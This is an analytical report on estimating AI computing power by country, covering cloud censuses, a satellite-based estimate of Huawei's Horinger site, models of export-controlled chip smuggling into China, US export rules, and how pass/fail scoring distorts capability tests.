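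These figures describe different machines, counted 19 months apart. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grew more than sixfold between the Oxford census and Epoch AI's figure, so most of the capacity of May 2025 did not exist at the time of the census.

The census covers only public cloud services from six companies, while Epoch AI's data include private and government clusters, but only those the researchers managed to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's figures, gives them as shares of that data set. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing is scarce. The data also omit some American clusters,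 so it is hard to say whether China's 15% share is too low.

Even without these differences, the census's own entries are enough to reverse the order of the two countries. Suppose every region had 1,000 chips, all of the best model it offered. A V100's highest rating is 125 trillion operations per second, or about 0.06 H100e. China's nine regions with A100s and eighteen with only V100s would then have about 4,000 H100e. The United States would have at least 11,400, nearly three times as much, mostly from its eight regions with H100s.

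The Oxford researchers did not present the count of 27 as a Chinese lead. They wrote that the United States had better chips and that China was trying to make up for this with quantity. They called the missing chip numbers "a notable weakness" of their method and asked the ten experts they interviewed about it. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The researchers concluded that adding chip quantities would probably not challenge the main patterns and would "more likely amplify them".

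Accounting for the size of cloud regions widens a country's lead only if its regions are also larger. The United States had eight of the nine regions with H100s and twice as many regions with A100s as China, and both leads would grow if its regions were also larger. The same is true of the gap between countries with AI chips in their public cloud and countries with none.

China leads 27 to 22 in number of regions, but it leads in total computing power only if its average region has more than 22/27, or 81%, of the computing power of the average American one. In the calculation above, it had less than 30%. Some of the experts thought Chinese regions might have extra V100s to compensate, but those regions would need nearly three times as many chips each for China to match the American total.

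The reply is also of little use for countries in the middle of the table. Britain had two regions with A100s and Germany one, and a single large site could reverse their order. Counting cloud regions can also miss a lot of computing power altogether. Finland's one cloud region offered none of the five chips, which put the country in the Compute Desert, yet the publicly funded LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention LUMI as a possible serious alternative to the commercial cloud.

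### Estimating size from outside

Analysts have several ways around the cloud companies' secrecy, and each produces a slightly different quantity.

Chip sales are the most direct measure. For AMD and Nvidia, You et al. start from each company's reported revenue, estimate how much of it came from AI chips, and divide that by an estimated price per chip. AMD earned roughly $1.8 billion from AI chips in the last quarter of 2024. If all of it came from the MI300X, which sold for between $10,000 and $15,000, AMD shipped between 120,000 and 180,000 chips. The calculation is harder for Huawei because You et al. rely on outside analysts, who disagree. Most estimates of 2024 sales of the older Ascend 910B were between 400,000 and 450,000 chips, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

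Sales figures give a world total but don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI assigns them to buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from other companies, so they barely appear in a table of owners.

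Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts the bare chip and connects it to its memory, so customs records can show where the chips go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Epoch AI used this fact to estimate each country's share of AI computing power.

Countries file the same goods under different product codes. The Federal Reserve found that the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade in July 2025 under three codes that include AI servers and their parts. The American records put most of it under one code, while Taiwan's had larger amounts under the other two. An analyst who looked at only one code would get very different totals for the same shipments depending on which country's records they used, so the Federal Reserve's staff add the three codes together.

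Electric power is easier to observe than chips, but it is a poor measure of computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts and projects 56 gigawatts for the United States by the end of 2026. That would give the United States a lead of a little over two to one, much smaller than its lead in computing power. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store email and run websites. Chips also differ in efficiency. The Decoder reports that the world's 15 million H100e needed just over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each, while the Huawei site described below uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.

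Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Anyone comparing national power figures should first check what kinds of building each one includes.

### A worked estimate: Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei has a large campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where it uses its own chips. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's computing power from satellite images and public documents. They estimated the site's electrical power from its cooling equipment, estimated the number of chips from that power, and converted the result to H100 equivalents (H100e).

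The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the north zone have few cooling towers. AI servers use so much power that they need far more cooling than this, so Cottier and Bye left the north zone out. A count of data-centre buildings would have included it. They found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and from that calculated that the servers could use 286 MW of power.

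The next step was to decide which buildings were running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghost images. These appeared above some of the cooling towers, and another image showed what looked like water vapour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that dates each stage of construction, also treats the cars parked outside one building as a sign of activity. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, and the fourth was due to start in December.

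A building's servers use less power than its full capacity, so Epoch AI multiplies that capacity by the reported share of server racks in use in the area, about 76%. This reduces the total for all four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW. The three running buildings account for 170 MW of that.

To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Cottier and Bye needed to know which models Huawei had installed. They assumed that each building received chips sold about four months before it opened, and used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out the mix. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with each chip and its share of the server using around 1.5 kilowatts. At 0.76 H100e for each 910C, plus a small amount for the 910Bs, the site has about 81,000 H100e.

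They give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the upper end is almost four times the lower. To check the estimate, they compared it with Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the country's largest sites, whereas a share of 80% would have meant that something was wrong.

The fourfold range is narrow enough for the main comparison, with the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, and even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. The range is too wide to rank Horinger within China, where Cottier and Bye think two other sites may match or slightly exceed it.

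Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing power grew more than fourfold in 14 months, from about 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026.

### Why Epoch AI's figures for China range from 5% to 15%

Epoch AI has published several estimates of China's share of AI computing power, and the highest is about three times the lowest. The table lists them alongside the Oxford count.

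| What the figure measures | China | United States | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 27% | 22% | October 2023 |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | 15% | About 75% | May 2025 |
| Computing power, by owner | Just over 5% | Over 70%, counting only five large companies | End of 2025 |
| Computing power, by location | About 10% | 72% | Since 2022 |

The lowest figure covers only chips that mainland Chinese companies bought. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 10% figure, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, counts chips by where they ended up, whoever owns them, and includes those that China makes.

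Smuggled chips could explain much of the gap between these two figures. China's share of just over 5% of about 20 million H100e is roughly 1 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 would raise that share to about 8%, with a range of 6% to 13% given the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate.

Chinese companies owned a larger share of the world's computing power in earlier years than at the end of 2025. 何 reports that the United States accounts for 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. A figure from May 2025 should therefore be somewhat higher for China than one from the end of that year, even with the same method. The 15% also depends on which clusters the researchers could find, as explained above.

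Counting chips instead of their computing power would change the result again. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is only about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on less powerful chips.

No single estimate suits every purpose. A government that wants to know which computers its laws can reach needs figures by location, while an analyst studying which companies control the supply needs figures by ownership. People most often want to know how much computing power Chinese developers can use. Neither figure measures this, because developers also rent computing power in other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented computing power too, since it covers only chips physically moved into China.

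### A ranking that included unbuilt sites

Quantities can mislead as badly as counts when nobody checks what went into them. In 2025, TRG Datacenters, a Texas company that runs data centres, published *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking of countries by total AI computing power. It put the United States first with 39.7 million H100 equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China came seventh with 400,000, behind South Korea, France and India. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported this under the headline *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025).

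The totals for the ten countries in the ranking add up to about 79 million H100e, and the Emirates' total alone is larger than either of Epoch AI's estimates for the whole world. Epoch AI counted just over 15 million in January 2026, several months after the ranking, and later estimated around 20 million for the end of 2025.

TRG Datacenters took its figures from Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, which include sites that companies have only announced. Epoch AI marks these as "Planned". Adding up the planned sites for five of the countries nearly reproduces the ranking:

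| Country | Total in the ranking (million H100e) | Planned sites in Epoch AI's data (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The match leaves little doubt that the ranking included them. Most of the Emirates' total comes from one entry, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030. Epoch AI lists it at 20 million H100e, which it describes as a very rough estimate from the stated power capacity. Another entry, of 2.5 million, is for an earlier phase of the same campus, so the ranking probably counted part of it twice. The American total seems to include 20 million for a Meta campus that Epoch AI labels a rumour and marks as unlikely.

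A reader could have spotted the problem without opening Epoch AI's data. TRG Datacenters also lists the number of AI chips in each country, including about 188,000 for the Emirates. Dividing 23.1 million H100e by 188,000 chips gives 123 H100e per chip, but a B300 equals only about 2.5 H100e. The likely reason is that many of the planned sites have an estimate of computing power but no chip count. This check would not have caught the problem for France, where the same division gives a believable 2.4 because Epoch AI's entries for the planned French sites include chip counts.

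If the table left out planned sites, the Emirates would have at most about 600,000 H100e and Saudi Arabia about 100,000. China, with 400,000, would then rank ahead of Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. Counting plans particularly disadvantages China because so few of its plans are public, which is why the Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

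## Estimating how many export-controlled chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but news reports continue to provide evidence that some get through. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Chinese AI models. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported in October that Malaysia had stopped the servers on their way to another Asian country.

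A prosecutor may only need to know that one chip was exported without a licence, since that is an offence, but a government that wants to know whether its controls are slowing Chinese AI needs to know how many chips got through. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty-six H100s would fill seven standard servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Either finding would lead to a "yes" on an indicator that records only whether restricted chips reach China.

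Even a positive result may not show that chips reached China. A trace of Blackwell chips in a model shows that its developer used them, but the developer could have rented them in another country, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

### Why the 2023 census found no H100s in China

The Oxford census of October 2023, which covered only public clouds, found no H100s in China. Its results for two other chips show how much such a census can miss.

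The census also found no A800s or H800s, the chips Nvidia made for China. Yet ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the United States restricted those too. Some may still have been on their way in October 2023, but a large number were almost certainly in the country already, and the census missed all of them. Buyers of smuggled chips have even more reason to stay out of public listings, because Nvidia and American officials can read them.

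The "no" for H100s may still have been closer to the truth in 2023 than it would be now. Late that year, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly small in scale and expected larger operations to follow.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

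Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In the larger one, involving about 141,000 H100e, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a student with six A100s, or about 2 H100e.

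The total of 282,000 could be too high or too low. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But journalists and investigators have probably missed many other chips. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the total excludes seizures like Malaysia's.

### Scaling up from a detection rate

A simple estimate corrects for both kinds of error:

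total = alleged amount × accuracy ÷ detection rate

Accuracy is the share of the alleged amount that really reached China, and the detection rate is the share of all smuggled computing power that appears in the allegations. Epoch AI's middle value for the accuracy of reporting is 80%. With that figure, the result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Calculation | Total (H100e) |
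|---|---|---|
| 10% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | 902,400 |
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

At 80%, the two corrections cancel, so the total equals the alleged amount. The estimate can be too low by more than it can be too high. If the true rate is 10% instead of 25%, the estimate is about 1.35 million H100e too low, but if the true rate is 80%, it is only about 620,000 too high.

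Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a middle value of about 25%, influenced by figures of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. That expectation is reasonable, but the comparison with tax evasion is loose. The range around the 25% is also unclear, because Epoch AI's main text gives 10% to 80% and a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

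A borrowed detection rate can also mislead if it is the share of smuggling schemes found instead of the share of chips. Suppose two schemes smuggle 100,000 chips each and a hundred schemes smuggle 1,000 each, for a total of 300,000 chips. If investigators find one large scheme and five small ones, they have found about 6% of the schemes but 35% of the chips. Dividing the 105,000 chips they found by 35% gives the correct total, but dividing by 6% gives 1.75 million, almost six times the true total.

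### Why Epoch AI's own figure is lower

Epoch AI's full model of diversion gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, well below the 902,400 in the table. The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results.

Most of the difference comes from the two largest cases, which Epoch AI discounts individually before applying the general accuracy figure. The Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI therefore lets the amount range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is a gap in an inventory, it lets the number of chips that reached China range from zero to 50,000.

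Taking the midpoint of each range reduces Supermicro from 141,000 to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed from 111,000 to about 56,000. With the other ten cases, the alleged amount falls from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the simple formula gives

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 611,000 H100e.

The rest of the gap presumably comes from the shapes of the simulation's ranges, which a single multiplication can't reproduce. Epoch AI's 90% range for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

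### A second estimate from the resale market

Epoch AI based a second estimate on the market inside China, where smuggled chips are sold. Selling them there is legal, and vendors want customers to find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order for 2,000.

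The model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000.

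The ranges matter more than the central estimate. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million, but those extremes would require every vendor to be tiny or every vendor to be enormous. Epoch AI's model makes such extremes rarer by letting vendors' sales vary individually as well as rise and fall together. It also allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when American restrictions on the H20 pushed buyers towards smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported sales of over $1 billion in that period, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e.

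The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The result is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure has less weight, because both models have a long upper tail. Suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million. Each has a median of 500,000, but the average of one draw from each has a median of 1.1 million, because a single high draw pulls the average up. The effect in Epoch AI's model is much smaller, but part of the increase over 530,000 comes from this averaging method rather than from evidence of more smuggling.

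Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two models' errors are independent. But the models share some evidence. The Financial Times report on the resale market repeatedly mentions Supermicro servers, and nobody knows how many of those servers also appear in the indictment.

The range is wide enough to matter for policy. If the true figure is 290,000 H100e, most of the illegal trade has already led to an investigation or indictment. If it is 1.6 million, smuggled chips provided most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and investigators have seen only a small part of the smuggling.

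### Earlier estimates and trade data

Grunewald and Fist at CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated it for 2025. Epoch AI's medians are higher in both years:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

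The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate is 28% higher than the earlier ones in chips but 54% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because it assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It includes fewer A100s than CNAS's estimate for 2024 and more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk's for 2025.

The table adds up to 415,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk's own total is 452,000. ChinaTalk counted each of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were A100s, each equivalent to roughly a third of an H100.

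All three medians lie within one another's ranges, but this is weaker support than it looks because the estimates partly share a source. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work. A single new case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case.

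Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have less to hide from Chinese ones. Fortune reports that the exporter of the servers Malaysia intercepted had declared them as electric components, which fits this pattern.

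If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through one country, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Adding this figure to the alleged cases could count some chips twice. Honest differences in record-keeping could also explain part of the gap. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they went next, so a server that travelled through Hong Kong could appear in only one of the two figures.

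### Chips designed to fall under the limit

American export rules mostly restrict chips by type. They set a cut-off for each chip's performance but don't limit how many chips below it can be exported.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to comply with US export limits. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of the restricted chips but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then produced the H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory.

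ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Those chips have the computing power of about 224,000 H100s, a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Measured by memory speed, which often matters more for inference, they are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

The limit made computing power for training much more expensive. Epoch AI puts the H20 sales at almost $18 billion, or about $82,000 per H100e. The chips in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100e before any smuggler's markup. Smuggled chips can resell for up to twice the original price, but even then they would cost less than half as much as H20s for the same computing power, which gave buyers a strong reason to smuggle. The limit did much less to restrict inference, because buyers could get an H100's worth of memory speed from H20s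 for only about $10,000.

The H200 raises the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of this chip, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Those sales would add about 3 million H100e, more than China could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would also more than double the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use, including chips they rent abroad.

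McGuire's three million was a scenario, not a forecast, and ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because they were unconfirmed.

### The rules now in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since added limits on quantity. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy for certain chips from presumed refusal of licences to case-by-case review. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount of that chip shipped to customers for use in the United States.

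Under the cap, a company can sell China at most half as many of each chip as it sells to American customers. Selling China three million H200s would therefore require selling six million to American customers. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, so the cap makes that scenario very unlikely. However, because the cap applies to each product separately, a company with a second eligible chip could sell China that chip too, up to the same limit.

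Until a second set of rules took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS treated remote use of a chip differently from an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an official opinion from 2009. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). That was more than they got from smuggling, legal imports or Chinese manufacturers.

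The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

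"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need just over a year to reach the European Union's training threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. The limit is low enough to stop a company from training the largest models with a total just below it.

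The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

| Rule | In force since | Limits type? | Limits quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips sent to China | October 2022, tightened in October 2023 | Yes | No |
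| Case-by-case review for certain chips sent to China | January 2026 | Yes | Yes, half of American shipments of the same chip |
| Licence for advanced chips sent to five other countries | November 2026 | Yes | No |
| Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | November 2026 | Yes | Yes, above 12,000,000 TPP |

### Why judge a chip by its type?

A type-based rule is much easier to enforce. An exporter can look up a chip's specifications before the sale, and a customs officer can compare the model number with a list. Neither has to know how many chips other companies have sold to the same buyer. A buyer also gains nothing by splitting an order into smaller ones, because every restricted chip needs a licence.

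Chip type also affects what a buyer can do with a given quantity. Developers who train a large model on slow chips have to buy, connect and power more of them. This is a reason to limit each chip's performance, but it doesn't justify leaving the number of chips unlimited, as the H20 sales showed. Type-based rules also need frequent revision, because designers can make chips that fit the current limit.

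Quantity limits create more work for companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit on remote access applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as one system. An operator has to decide which of its sites count as linked, identify each customer's ultimate owner, and watch for changes after the chips arrive. The law firm recommends that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

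Ten unlinked data centres with 700 H100s each, or 7,000 in total, could apparently serve Chinese customers without any of them crossing the limit. Counting linked sites together and unlinked sites separately makes sense for training, because unlinked sites are poorly suited to training one large model. But a company can run finished models across many sites, so this way of counting can miss computing capacity used for that purpose.

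Quantity limits probably suit rented computing better than exported chips. A cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing, so it can check a running total against the limit. A chip seller usually loses track of its products after the first sale, and the missing Megaspeed chips show how hard it is to count them later.

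## Scoring capability tests

Many capability tests grade each task as passed or failed, so a model that does most of a task gets the same score as a model that does none of it. On long tasks, this can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

### How steady progress becomes a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of passing is p^20.

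| Step accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If errors are independent, raising step accuracy from 80% to 99% raises the pass rate about seventyfold. At lower accuracies, the pass rate hardly changes. Four successive models that get 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of steps right would pass about 0, 0, 1 and 12 tasks out of 100. Each model is ten points more accurate than the last, but almost all of the gain in tasks passed comes with the fourth.

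Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, and the mistakes may cluster in the same attempts. Both effects make a pass more likely than the formula predicts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Benchmark designers often deliberately choose tasks from the flat part of this curve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) includes advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known test of fixing software bugs. Press wants leading models to score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, so that it stays useful as they improve. That is sensible for a test meant to last, but with pass/fail grading it puts today's models where the score is least informative. Given 100 tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 0.1% would fail them all nine times out of ten.

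### Are the jumps real?

Language models improve gradually on most tests as developers make them larger, but on some tests scores stay near zero and then rise abruptly. Researchers called the abilities measured by these tests "emergent", and some concluded that a model has to reach a certain size before it can learn them. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring caused the jumps. A test that accepts only an exact match gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer, but a continuous score would show smooth improvement.

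Under this argument, models can still divide into those that have a skill and those that lack it, with few in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found such a split in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that usually got the sums right and one that usually failed.

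A developer who trains one model of each size can therefore see a jump when a new model happens to score in the upper cluster. The same sizes trained with different seeds can produce a smooth curve.

To check whether exact matching had created the two clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous score based on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token. Both clusters still appeared under this score.

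The same pattern appeared in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The researchers made 80 copies, reset part of each copy's top layer to different random values, and trained each one on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10% questions, some copies stayed near 0% and the rest reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The copies trained with 10% questions also formed separate clusters under a continuous score.

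The Qwen experiment is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because much of the jump came from learning the answer format. Both experiments used small models, since training hundreds of copies of a leading model would cost far too much. But the experiments show that a continuous score won't always remove a jump.

In the addition experiment, the share of training runs that succeeded mostly rose smoothly as the models got larger, even though the most common result jumped. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting both how likely a model is to acquire the skill and how well it will perform if it does.

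If test scores form two clusters, a cut-off between them loses little information, as when people are divided into smokers and non-smokers. Testers need the continuous scores to check whether the clusters exist.

The dispute matters for safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, which assumes that general capability won't jump far if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Google DeepMind wants to forecast when models will reach a dangerous level so that safeguards are ready in time. The clusters don't contradict this assumption, because they concern narrow skills. But a narrow skill can be dangerous too, and a forecast based on pass rates could give little warning before a model acquires it.

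### When yes-or-no questions favour the wrong model

Yes-or-no scoring can also reverse the ranking of models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this in *Is Capability a Liability?* using a strategy game in which computer players build rival empires. They stopped each game partway, gave language models a written report on the state of play, and asked them to forecast what would happen in later turns.

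Each yes-or-no question was paired with a continuous one. For example, the yes-or-no question might be whether the Romans would have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60, and the continuous question would be how much they would have. The model answered the continuous question with five values, ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its forecast.

The researchers scored the yes-or-no answers with the Brier score, (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They scored the continuous answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off. Lower scores are better on both measures.

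They then compared the results with each model's Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On the most distant forecasts, more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (rank correlation +0.45 across 27 models) but worse on the continuous questions (−0.42 across 28 models). On the nearest forecasts, more capable models did better on the continuous questions (+0.67), so the problem appeared only in longer-range forecasts.

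When the researchers calculated yes-or-no scores from the continuous forecasts themselves, the relationship between capability and accuracy again changed sign, so the wording of the questions wasn't the cause.

The main cause was the high end of the forecasts. More capable models recognised fast growth and extended it further, which worsened their scores when the growth stopped. For example, suppose two models each give a 90% chance that a treasury of 100 coins will grow, and it reaches 150. Both get a Brier score of 0.01. But one model put its 90% value, the amount it thought the treasury had a 90% chance of not exceeding, at 300 coins, and the other put it at 3,000. When a 90% value is too high, the usual penalty is a tenth of the excess, so the first model loses 15 points and the second loses 285.

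Simulated epidemics supported this explanation. The continuous correlation was −0.62 when cases grew exponentially before a public health measure reduced them, and +0.61 when they grew linearly before a similar drop. In American measles records from 1928 to 1962, it was −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead, while the yes-or-no scores were almost unrelated to capability.

The effect didn't appear for influenza, and telling the models that they were forecasting COVID-19 cases removed it for that disease. The 95% confidence interval for the strategy-game result runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so that result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but similar results for measles, house prices and hyperinflation make it more convincing. One hyperinflation forecast by Claude Opus 4.6 included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central estimates were about seven million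 times too high. The model would probably still have done well on a question about whether prices would rise.

### What a third grade adds

Testers often use one language model to grade another's answers against a list of criteria. If the grader gives only passes and fails, a large change in quality can leave the results unchanged. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) works out which changes go undetected.

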